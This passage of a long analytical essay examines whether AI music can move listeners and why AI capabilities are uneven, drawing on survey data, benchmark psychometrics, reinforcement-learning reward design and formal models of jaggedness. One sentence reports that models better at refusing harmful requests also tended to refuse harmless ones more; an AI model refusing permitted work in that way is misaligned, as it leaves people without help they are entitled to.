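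Many people have chosen to hear Monet, but it is hard to tell how many were moved. Her record deal, reportedly worth $3 million, brought publicity, and some people will have played the song out of curiosity. The radio chart covers only a small number of stations. Billboard found unusually many paid downloads of some AI-assisted songs, and El País mentions the possibility that other creators bought them to train new models. Gatekeeping, on the other hand, reduces the number of people who hear her. *Xania Monet Wins Four at the First AI Music Awards* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that at an awards ceremony for AI music in November, the executive Romel Murphy said the radio company iHeartRadio had taken Monet off its stations because she was AI.

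The second survey by Deezer and Ipsos, published in November 2026, covered 9,000 people in eight countries. Of those who used streaming services, 74 per cent thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. According to Deezer's records, about 57 per cent of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October had at least one such track. These are different groups of people, and having one AI track in a library of hundreds is weak evidence of attachment to it. Still, the figures suggest that many people keep AI songs without knowing it.

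People's stated intentions are also hard to interpret. According to Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music*, 43 per cent of streaming users in the same survey said they would skip a fully AI-generated song, while 61 per cent said they would listen at least once out of curiosity. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so some people must have said both.

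Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters, in the story carried by The Straits Times, that people replay AI songs they like as they would any other song, but feel "much less attachment to AI artists". He gave no figures. If he is right, listeners can be attached to a song without being equally attached to its artist, and stream counts measure at best their attachment to the song.

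### Better sound can change beliefs

Improving a recording can change what listeners think its origin is. Among listeners who had to guess a song's origin, Stammer and colleagues found that songs that sounded more human were also better liked, with a correlation of 0.78 across songs. Suno's tracks scored 3.64 out of 6 for humanness and Stable Audio's 2.88. Music from a better generator can therefore avoid the penalty when nobody discloses that it is AI-generated. The Velvet Sundown, for example, passed a million monthly Spotify listeners in 2025 before the people behind the band confirmed that its music was AI-generated, as Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* recounts.

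Emotional impact gained this way depends on a false belief and may fade when listeners learn the truth. The second premise therefore also needs to require that listeners know AI made the song. Streaming services are increasingly telling them through labels, though Apple's and Spotify's labels rely on record companies and distributors to be honest.

"AI made it" can describe very different levels of human involvement. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 54 per cent of people thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, but 45 per cent accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. People who make AI music can also add a person to the performance. At the November awards, Lawrence saw Olivia B. Moore open with a poem, speak over her AI track while a dancer performed, and hand out handwritten love notes. These additions gave the audience someone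 to respond to without improving the sound.

### One recording under two names

Suppose a company releases the same recording to two similar audiences. It tells the first audience that a human sang the song, and they rate how much it moved them at 7 out of 10. It tells the second audience that AI made the song, and their rating is 6. Because the sound is identical, the difference comes from what the second audience believes and how much that matters to them, not from a lack of skill at making sounds that move people.

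Now compare the recording with a great artist's song that scores 8.5. Let I(song, maker) be a song's average impact when listeners believe it has that maker. The gap between the human song h and the AI song a then splits into two parts:

I(h, human) − I(a, AI) = [I(h, human) − I(a, human)] + [I(a, human) − I(a, AI)]

With these invented figures, 2.5 = 1.5 + 1. The 1.5 is the difference between the two songs when listeners believe the same thing about who made them. It comes from the music itself, so a better system could remove it. The 1 is the disclosure effect. The argument's conclusion holds whenever disclosure lowers impact, but the difference in the music may still be much larger. In blind tests, for example, listeners recognised rage less often in AI music than in human music, which disclosure can't explain because they weren't told who made it.

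The split also depends on who people are told made the songs when the two are compared. Suppose the great artist's song would score 8 if people thought AI had made it. Comparing both songs under an AI label then gives a musical difference of 2 and a label effect of 0.5. This differs from the split under a human label because the AI label lowers the AI song's score more than the great artist's. In Wu and Holmes's second study, AI labels also seemed to lower engagement more for pieces that AI had actually composed, though this could have been chance. There may therefore be no single figure for how much of the gap is due to a lack of capability.

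A song's emotional impact depends on both the AI system and the audience. The system determines which recordings it can make, how reliably it makes them, and how they sound to someone with given beliefs. Listeners bring those beliefs and decide whether it matters to them that a person made the song.

Being a person with a life to sing about is plausibly part of a performer's ability, because a singer meets an audience and responds to it, so AI may lack an ability here. The argument is less convincing for songwriting. A songwriter is no less skilled when a listener doesn't know who wrote the song, even if knowing would have moved the listener more. How much this matters for AGI depends on whether the definition requires artistic impact.

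### Changing attitudes and constructed artists

If the disclosure effect comes from the audience, it could disappear without any improvement in AI. At the November awards, the hosts pointed out that people once said music made with synthesisers, drum machines and Auto-Tune wasn't real. AI songs may become ordinary in the same way.

So far, attitudes toward AI music have mostly become less favourable. Friedrichsen and colleagues surveyed 2,000 German speakers in 2018 and 2021 and found no clear rejection of AI-composed music. KIOS reports that the market research company Luminate found net interest in AI's use in music fell from −13 to −20 per cent between May and November 2025, most noticeably among young listeners. In the United States, the share of people who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points in a year, to 37 per cent, according to Deezer. In Germany, 33 per cent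 now expect fully AI-generated music to become popular, down from 46 per cent (Schwarzkopp 2026, *Deezer-Studie*).

Acceptance fell over the same period even though music generators improved a great deal, which is good evidence that acceptance and capability are separate. Many objections have little to do with sound. In the Deezer survey, 69 per cent thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods, and paying musicians or licensing their work might do more to change their minds than a better voice model. Attitudes also differ between countries. In Brazil, 61 per cent see AI as a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35 per cent across all eight countries, so the same labelled song might do better in São Paulo than in Chicago.

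A different reply is that human artists' personas are partly invented too. El País argues that authenticity is an effect, and that Monet uses techniques commercial music has polished for decades, such as an intimate tone and a story of fragility. NPR's *Is 2026 the fakest year in music?* (2026) describes a year of manufactured fans and supposed "industry plants", and quotes the singer James Blake complaining that every part of the system is faked. If fans can love a human star whose image was designed by a marketing department, they might also love a character that AI helped to create.

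A story does not have to be true to move people, but they do have to believe it or at least enjoy it as fiction. A manufactured pop star is still a person who can perform live, grow old and disappoint people. Spotify looks for signs of a real person before it verifies an artist, including concert dates and linked social accounts, according to VICE's *Spotify’s New Verify Badge Will Call Out AI-Generated Slop*.

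Monet falls between the two cases. Her face and voice are artificial, but the words come from Jones, who has spent years writing poems about her own life and those of her friends and family. Some of Monet's fans may be attached to the character, and others to Jones. An experiment could separate the two by telling some listeners about Jones and telling others that AI wrote the words too.

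## Whether one general capability lies behind the separate skills

Better AI could remove the part of the gap in music that comes from the sound. One reason to expect this is that models that are better at mathematics are usually better at most other things researchers test. Psychologists noticed a similar pattern in people more than a century ago, and researchers now apply the psychologists' methods to AI.

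### What a general factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. People with better verbal skills, for example, tend to have better spatial skills and memories. According to Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, the average correlation between such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, explained the pattern.

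A general factor is a statistical dimension that captures how far scores on different tests rise and fall together. One way to extract it is principal component analysis. Researchers first standardise each test by turning its scores into z-scores, measured here from the average of all the test-takers. They then look for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from one test-taker to the next. This is the first principal component, and a test-taker's score on it is:

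G = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₖzₖ

Each z is a standardised score, each v is the weight of that test, and k is the number of tests. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variation. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and each later component does the same with what is left.

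Researchers usually report the share of all the variation that the first component explains. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, r, the share is:

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.9, the first principal component explains 3.7/4, or about 93 per cent, of the variance in scores. It would still explain 25 per cent if the four tests were unrelated, so the percentage means little without the number of tests. In people, a general factor typically explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

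### A summary or a cause

A general factor summarises test scores, but a single ability may or may not produce those scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calls the summary psychometric g and the supposed ability psychological g. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor can appear without a single underlying ability, because different tests may draw on some of the same small skills.

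Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws equally on a random 70 of them. Two tests will share 49 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. Principal component analysis would find a strong general factor, even though the example includes no general ability.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* makes a similar distinction for AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

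Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the search for a hidden cause and measure how well a model performs across a broad range of tasks. That is sensible advice for someone choosing a model. But whether progress in mathematics will carry over to songs depends on what causes the progress, which a high average does not show.

### How strong the factor is in AI

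In March 2024 Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-duplicates and kept 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, everyday reasoning, and knowledge of subjects such as law and health. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor explained about 66 per cent of the variance. A set of mathematics questions correlated most strongly with this factor.

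The factor is stronger than the one in people, but partly because people get tired and distracted and take shorter tests, which makes their scores noisier and lowers the correlations. Ilić and Gignac also had no tests of spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger factor. For this reason, they called their finding "artificial general ability" and avoided the term AGI.

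Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, and only 19 models had results on all five core benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, primary-school word problems, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among those 19 models, the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance.

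The share of variance that a general factor explains depends on which tests researchers include as well as on the models, and a wider range of tests can give a much lower figure. In Epoch AI's collection, which included tests of operating a computer and understanding video, the first component explained only about half of the variance. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a single factor explained 47 per cent of the variance across eight safety benchmarks and fitted the data poorly. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a test that penalises refusing harmless ones.

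Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, offer the best evidence that a general factor is only part of the explanation. They analysed how more than 4,000 models answered individual questions on six benchmarks, and preferred an account with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models reliably scored higher on the general factor. But the part of instruction-following that the general factor didn't explain depended mostly on how developers had fine-tuned the model, and almost not at all on its size. So each gain seems to be partly shared across many domains and partly specific to one.

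### A strong factor in an uneven system

Even a perfect general factor would not make a system's abilities even. Suppose three successive models take tests in mathematics and music, each marked out of 100:

| Model | Mathematics | Music | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Second | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Third | 80 | 20 | 60 |

The music score is always a quarter of the mathematics score, so their correlation is 1 and the first principal component explains all of the variance. But the gap between the two scores still doubles when the mathematics score doubles.

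The analysis misses the gap because standardising removes it. The averages are 60 and 15, and the standard deviations are about 16.3 and 4.1, so in both subjects the first model is 1.22 standard deviations below average and the third is 1.22 above. The jaggedness index can detect such a gap because it compares each score with people's scores instead of other models'.

Two skills can also be uncorrelated across models even when each model scores about the same in both. If three models scored 79, 80 and 81 in mathematics and 80, 79 and 80 in music, the correlation would be zero, although each model's two scores would differ by only one point.

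A correlation also doesn't measure how fast one ability rises with another. If the pattern in the table continued, a model with full marks in mathematics would score only 25 in music. The single rising water level in Moravec's picture could therefore cover mathematics long before it reached music.

Real models show this combination of a strong factor and odd weaknesses. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They also gave ten leading models some tests that psychologists use on people. One test involves opening boxes to find hidden tokens while avoiding boxes that cannot contain one. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image, and 0.99 when it also had a text description. Eleven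 people given a record of their earlier moves averaged 0.98 across the versions of the test.

### Why the scores rise together

Much of the correlation between benchmark scores arises because later models are better at nearly everything. A 2019 model will do worse than a 2025 model at both programming and history, even if the two abilities are unrelated. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that comparing models from many different years inflates such figures.

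Krakauer tested how much of the common factor comes from models improving over time. For each of the five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to the scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Models that scored above the line on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others, so the passage of time cannot explain the whole factor.

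Model size explains some of the correlation between tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 reasoning and language tasks. It fell to 0.48 after allowing for the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies partly reflects size. The factor can still be meaningful, because a larger model may be more capable at many things. But size is a design choice, and it could help with each task for a different reason.

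Kearns's results also depend on how the scores are scaled. In the original analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. When Kearns put the scores on a different scale, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 per cent, even without size in the model. The same scores can therefore suggest either one dominant ability or two nearly equal ones.

Another reason for the correlation is that models learn from much of the same internet text. A company that collects more of this text, or filters it better, will probably improve both its model's knowledge of history and its programming ability. This resembles Thomson's explanation, except that the data overlap rather than the skills.

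Developers also know which tests people will use to judge their models. Google published results on 19 benchmarks when it released Gemini 3. A company that prepares its models for all the usual tests can raise all the scores without any one ability causing the rise. Human intelligence testing has no close equivalent, because nobody designs people to score well on the tests.

Epoch AI named its second component "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it. They were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming had apparently not made Claude exceptional at mathematics. The weakness in mathematics did not last, as the Riemann proof shows, but Claude's improvement fits either world because it could have come from a general advance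 or from work aimed at mathematics.

### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as companies began to build different kinds of model. The evidence comes from four of the five core benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science:

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
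| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It includes only four models, far too few to show whether reasoning models pulled ahead in mathematics without improving as much in general knowledge, though that would be natural. Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period, which removes any real relationship between tests. In 5 per cent of the shuffles, the first component still explained 64 per cent or more. Chance would produce a figure that high more often with four models, so the last row is compatible with anything from a strong general factor to none. Krakauer accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor.

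The benchmarks may also account for part of the fall in correlation. Once the best models approach full marks on a test, the remaining differences between their scores are mostly noise, which does not correlate with differences on other tests.

Krakauer puts more weight on a fall in the first component's share from 92 to 77 per cent between the second and third periods, using all five benchmarks and seven models in each period. He argues that models within a period are too close in age for the general trend to matter. But the second period lasted 13 months and included models as different as Llama 2 and GPT-4, while the third lasted only six months. A narrower range of ability tends to lower correlations by itself. When Krakauer instead added models in order of release and kept all the earlier ones, the first component's share on four benchmarks never fell below 90 per cent.

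Krakauer also looked for trade-offs by removing the first component and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, which he interprets as a sign that models get worse at one ability as they get better at another. Most of this follows from the arithmetic, because once a model's overall level is subtracted, a result above that level on one test has to be balanced by results below it on others. With five equally weighted tests and equal leftover variation, the remaining correlations would average −0.25 without any real trade-off, and Krakauer's average −0.24.

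### Creative tasks

Ilić and Gignac, Krakauer, and Haznitrama and colleagues included no artistic tasks in their tests. Their general factors therefore cannot show whether the ability to move a listener rises with the other abilities they tested.

The closest evidence comes from writing. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on 67 datasets in six areas, including stories, figurative language, humour and scientific ideas. One creativity factor explained 81.5 per cent of the variance across the six areas, and it was related to general knowledge and reasoning but separable from them. On five tasks that people also took, creativity was more general across tasks in the models than in people, though the best person still beat the best model.

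This is evidence that a model with better scientific ideas will usually write better stories too. But AI judges scored the answers on 24 of the datasets, and if they gave higher scores to the same fluent style on all of them, that would raise the correlations. Readers could react quite differently, as experts and lay readers did to AI prose.

The link with general ability also depends on what researchers count as creativity. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, compared creative benchmarks with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning:

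| Creative benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes on creative writing | 0.87 |
| EQ-Bench | An AI judge's preferences between pieces of writing | 0.77 |
| Mazur | AI judges' ratings of stories with required elements | 0.47 |
| NoveltyBench | Variety and quality of repeated answers | −0.32 |
| Hivemind | Variety of repeated answers | −0.59 |

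More capable models tended to write better but repeat themselves more. When Schapiro and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for lists of words as different from one another as possible, it included "quasar" in 39 of 40 lists. Variety matters in art because repeating a good song doesn't produce a new one. The ability to produce varied work seems to be a creative ability that gets worse as general ability improves.

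*Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) finds that creative-writing rankings based on users' votes closely follow rankings for other abilities. Even this strong correlation is hard to interpret, because good writing requires a command of language and the ability to follow instructions. Removing the effect of general ability would therefore also remove part of what makes the writing good.

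Music poses a more basic problem, because researchers can extract a general factor only when the same systems take all the tests, and the systems that write proofs are mostly not the ones that generate songs. Claude can work on proofs, while Suno only generates music. Researchers could test language models on both mathematics and lyric writing, but lyrics are only part of a song. An advance in Claude's mathematics can improve Suno's music only indirectly, for example if Anthropic and Suno adopt the same training method.

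## Why some abilities grow faster than others

One proposed cause of uneven progress is that some fields lack a program that can mark answers. A training method that works very well for mathematics needs such a program, so it would be hard to adopt for songs. Researchers also point to the training data, developers' choice of targets, the consequences of errors, and knowledge that never reaches the model. These proposed causes overlap, and some of them give reason to expect AI music to improve quickly.

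### Training with a checker

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a score, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a verifiable reward if it comes from an automatic check of correctness. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), these checks can use proof checkers for mathematics, test suites for programs, wins and losses for games, and databases for factual questions.

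Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training strengthens or weakens each answer according to its advantage over the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

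Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and two of eight answers are right. The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the reasoning in the two right answers more likely, even though nobody has explained why that reasoning worked. If all eight answers are wrong, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from the question.

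During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Nobody taught the model how to reason, but it began to write longer answers in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

Lean makes it possible to reward whole proofs as well as final answers. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, the system described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). A language model translated about a million mathematics problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them one step at a time, and Lean checked the results. AlphaProof lost a point for each step, which favoured short proofs. Bad translations did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

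For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated simpler or more general versions and trained on those, which gave it some successes to learn from. Training this way allowed it to solve another 15 per cent of the problems in two collections from mathematics competitions. Together with a separate system for geometry, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

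Rewarding a model for correct answers can improve its reasoning more than its other abilities. R1-Zero was weak at writing and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so Guo and colleagues trained its successor, R1, in stages. One stage, aimed at reasoning, raised the AIME score from 59 to 74 per cent, but raised the model's win rate in conversation, as judged by another AI, only from 50.1 to 55.8 per cent. The last stage, which also rewarded answers that people would prefer, raised the win rate from 62.1 to 87.6 per cent and barely changed the AIME score.

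This might suggest that mathematics is ahead simply because it has a checker, but a controlled experiment complicates that explanation. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the kind of prompt and the reward:

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
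| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, predicted preference | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The preference reward came from another model, which predicts what people will like and has no access to the correct answers. It improved mathematics about as much as the automatic check did. The check improved conversation much less, and a model trained with a similar check on 46 times as many prompts did no better. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) describes another gain without a checker. The researchers trained a model on programming problems, using a reward calculated from the model itself, and its average mathematics score rose from 48.3 to 56.6 per cent.

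These were small models, and the automatic check still did better on the hardest contest problems, with 14.3 per cent against 11.7. A preference model may identify a good answer to a school problem, but nobody would trust it to mark a new proof of a famous conjecture. Verifiable rewards therefore probably matter most at the top of a field, where AI music is also most in doubt.

If this explanation is right, AI's progress in science should be fast in proofs, programs and calculations, and slower in choosing questions, because no program can tell whether a question deserves years of work. The record so far fits this prediction. Progress in laboratory science should be somewhere in between, since an experiment can check a hypothesis but may take weeks.

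### What would mark a song

Software can check parts of a song. *Towards Hallucination-Free Music* (2025) generated 86,746 songs, automatically scored the errors in the sung lyrics, and used the scores to train a model to make fewer errors. But a song with every word sung correctly can still fail to move listeners, so developers also need people's judgements.

Usually people compare pairs of songs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), Herremans and Roy give the standard formula, where r is the reward model's score for a song:

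P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If song A scores one point more than song B, the formula predicts that listeners will choose A 73 per cent of the time. The developers then train the music generator to produce songs that score highly.

*WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate reward models for musicality, accurate lyrics and how well a song fits the request. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) reports about 2,000 training pairs, which came from experts ranking songs in groups of four. An earlier system, MusicRL, used about 300,000 pairs. Both numbers are small compared with AlphaProof's 80 million problems, and Lean can check new attempts automatically.

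More seriously, such comparisons mostly measure immediate liking. On Music Arena, a website where people compare AI music, each vote records only one overall choice, and *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) finds that musicality influences that choice far more than fit to the request. The vote doesn't record how strongly the listener felt, so a song that 55 per cent of listeners slightly prefer would beat one that the other 45 per cent would love for the rest of their lives. Clicks and quick ratings also favour immediate liking, because people can give them after one hearing.

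Lasting attachment would be a better reward, but it is slow to measure. Suppose a company wanted 2,000 comparisons, each judged by 20 people who had lived with both songs for a month. It would need 40,000 people, and it would have to repeat the exercise once the generator improved. The results would also be noisy, since some people would love a song because of what happened to them that month. They would depend on the audience too, since Herremans and Roy point out that musical taste varies with culture, age and personal experience, and changes over time.

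Companies might avoid the wait by training a reward model to predict from a recording whether people will still play the song years after first hearing it. Streaming services already have data on this, although publicity and habit also affect it. Without such a shortcut, this cause should make AI songs improve quickly at pleasing people on first hearing but slowly at keeping their interest over the years.

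### Training data and a sliding-tile puzzle

The same training data can make a model very good at hard tasks and bad at easy ones. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (2026), Aatish Bhatia trained a small language model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia scrambled a million boards at random, solved them with an algorithm, and wrote each solution as a string of symbols, with 16 for the starting board and then one for each move. The model learned to predict the next symbol, much as an LLM learns to predict the next word.

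The model solved all but two of 3,000 new random boards. Bhatia then gave it a board one move from the solution. It played a few moves and lost by trying to move a stuck tile. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. The model had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent.

Only about one in three million random boards is easy enough to solve within 20 moves, so a million of them would probably include none. Nearly finished boards appeared at the end of every solution in the model's training data, but always after a long list of moves and almost never as a starting position. A child would start with easy puzzles, whereas this model learned from hard ones because those were common in its data.

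This tiny model learned only from puzzle solutions, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how much of a chatbot's unevenness comes from it. Larger models have made comparable mistakes. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covers an analysis of 160 attempts at ARC-AGI-3, in which models confused new games with familiar ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout. Mitchell reports in The Yale Review that the older GPT-4 did very well on programming questions published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

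A large written record should make AI strong in sciences such as physics. In mathematics, developers can also generate problems and check the answers with the proof assistant Lean. Music has plenty of finished recordings, which should make AI competent in familiar styles. But few of those recordings are great songs, and there is little record of the drafts that songwriters threw away, or why.

Gaps in data may also be among the easiest to close. Bhatia's model would probably solve easy boards if its training included enough of them. When researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on authors' complete works, without inventing a checker for prose, experts went from disliking its imitations to preferring them.

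### What developers aim for

Companies decide which data to collect and which behaviour to reward, and the stages of R1's training show how strongly those decisions affect a model's strengths and weaknesses. The reasons developers choose one target over another are harder to establish. Mitchell points to the rewards for high benchmark scores. Conferences are more likely to accept papers that beat earlier results, and companies announce new models by citing the tests on which those models beat competitors. An ability with a well-known test should therefore attract more work than an equally useful one without such a test. This account is plausible, but Mitchell does not estimate how much unevenness these incentives cause.

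If AI improves fastest at what developers target, it should advance faster in scientific fields with famous problems and respected benchmarks, as it has in mathematics. Music companies have good reason to work on songs, but moving listeners to tears was not one of WanSong's three targets. Developers could change their targets in the next training run, so a gap caused by those targets is weak evidence about what AI can learn.

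### What a mistake costs

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while a system makes its mistakes. Narayanan found AI research tools more useful than agents that shop on the web, where a mistake wastes money and not just time.

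A failed proof wastes only computing time. Claude could try 650 ideas for the Riemann hypothesis without harming anyone, but nobody would let a system try 650 treatments on a patient. On this basis, we would expect AI to advance faster in mathematics than in medicine, but not faster than in music, because a bad song is quick to make and easy to skip. If the consequences of errors were the main cause of unevenness, AI songs should be improving about as fast as AI proofs.

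### Knowledge that never reaches the model

Some tasks depend on knowledge that nobody has put into words. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, contrasts a programmer with a colleague who manages grants. The programmer can paste all the code into a model. The colleague works with several awkward online systems and partly outdated guidance, and has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone. The colleague's work isn't very hard intellectually, but much of the knowledge it requires exists only in people's heads.

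Laboratory work can be similar. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds out why they don't quite work and builds new ones. Toner doubts that an AI without hands-on experience could advise him as well as a colleague with decades in the lab. Other kinds of laboratory work suit AI better, including some in materials science where machines can mix a compound and measure its properties. If this explanation is right, AI should remain stronger in mathematics, whose context mostly fits on the page, than in experimental science, and its ability should vary a good deal between experimental fields.

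For music, the prediction depends on how much a model can learn about human life from text and recordings. Mitchell quotes Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning, who think a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. Sutskever argued in 2023 that a network learns about people's "hopes, dreams, and motivations" by predicting their words. Millions of people have written about heartbreak, but a model has much less information about what happens when a singer notices that the room has gone quiet and decides to repeat a verse. If that kind of knowledge matters, writing a convincing sad song should be easier for AI than performing one for a particular audience.

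### Two formal accounts

Two papers from 2026 treat unevenness mathematically. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer changes along the line like a random walk, so nearby tasks usually have similar answers. The AI knows the answers at randomly scattered points and estimates the others by drawing a straight line between the nearest two. For a task x between known points a and b, its uncertainty is:

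σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the crossing. For the same reason, users meet an AI's gaps more often than the average gap would suggest. If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the average gap around a random task is 2/λ. The expected error is 1/(3λ).

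Doubling the number of known points halves the expected error, but the gaps between points stay just as uneven relative to their average. Gans proves that the standard deviation of the gaps always equals that average. On the bridge, the spans would shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and people would still travel 80 per cent of the distance on the longer ones.

The proof is correct, but it relies on new knowledge arriving in the same random pattern as the old. If engineers instead put one new pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span, the spans would be 2, 4 and 4 metres, which is much more even. Gans treats such targeted work as a separate investment from scale. Relative unevenness can also stop mattering. If any span under 6 metres is safe, the original bridge is dangerous and the one with twice as many pylons is safe, though it is just as uneven. All these results follow from the assumptions, not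 from measurements of real models.

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) model the training process. Each training step changes the parameters slightly, and they define an ability's share of a step as its part of the total change across all abilities. They measure jaggedness as the variance of the abilities' gains. They assume that training never makes the relevant abilities worse, and that an ability's gain in each step stays within fixed limits relative to its share and the size of the step.

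Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of jaggedness when some abilities receive larger total shares than others. They also derive that, with a fixed training budget, a larger share for one ability leaves less for the rest, because the shares add up to one. This trade-off need not apply to abilities that rely on the same internal structure, because improving one also improves the other.

The main theorem holds if the same abilities stay ahead throughout training, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose mathematics gets 90 per cent of one training step and music gets 10 per cent. In a second step, which is twice as productive, mathematics gets 30 per cent and music gets 70 per cent. Mathematics has the larger total share, 1.2 against 0.8, but both abilities gain 1.5, so there is no jaggedness. Shu and Wei's measure also differs from the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues. If training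 improved only a system's weakest ability, Shu and Wei's measure would rise although the profile became more even.

Shu and Wei make five predictions but test none of them. For example, they expect unevenness early in training to predict later unevenness better than a model's size does, and they expect larger models to remain uneven if the objective stays narrow. They also expect neglected abilities to recover when developers add an objective for them. Experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues fit that last prediction, since preference rewards greatly improved conversation with little or no loss in mathematics, but neither team measured the shares.

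Neither theory by itself predicts that music will lag behind science. The gaps Gans describes could fall anywhere, and Shu and Wei's theory applies to songs only if someone first works out how much a training objective rewards musical ability.

### Whether the unevenness will last

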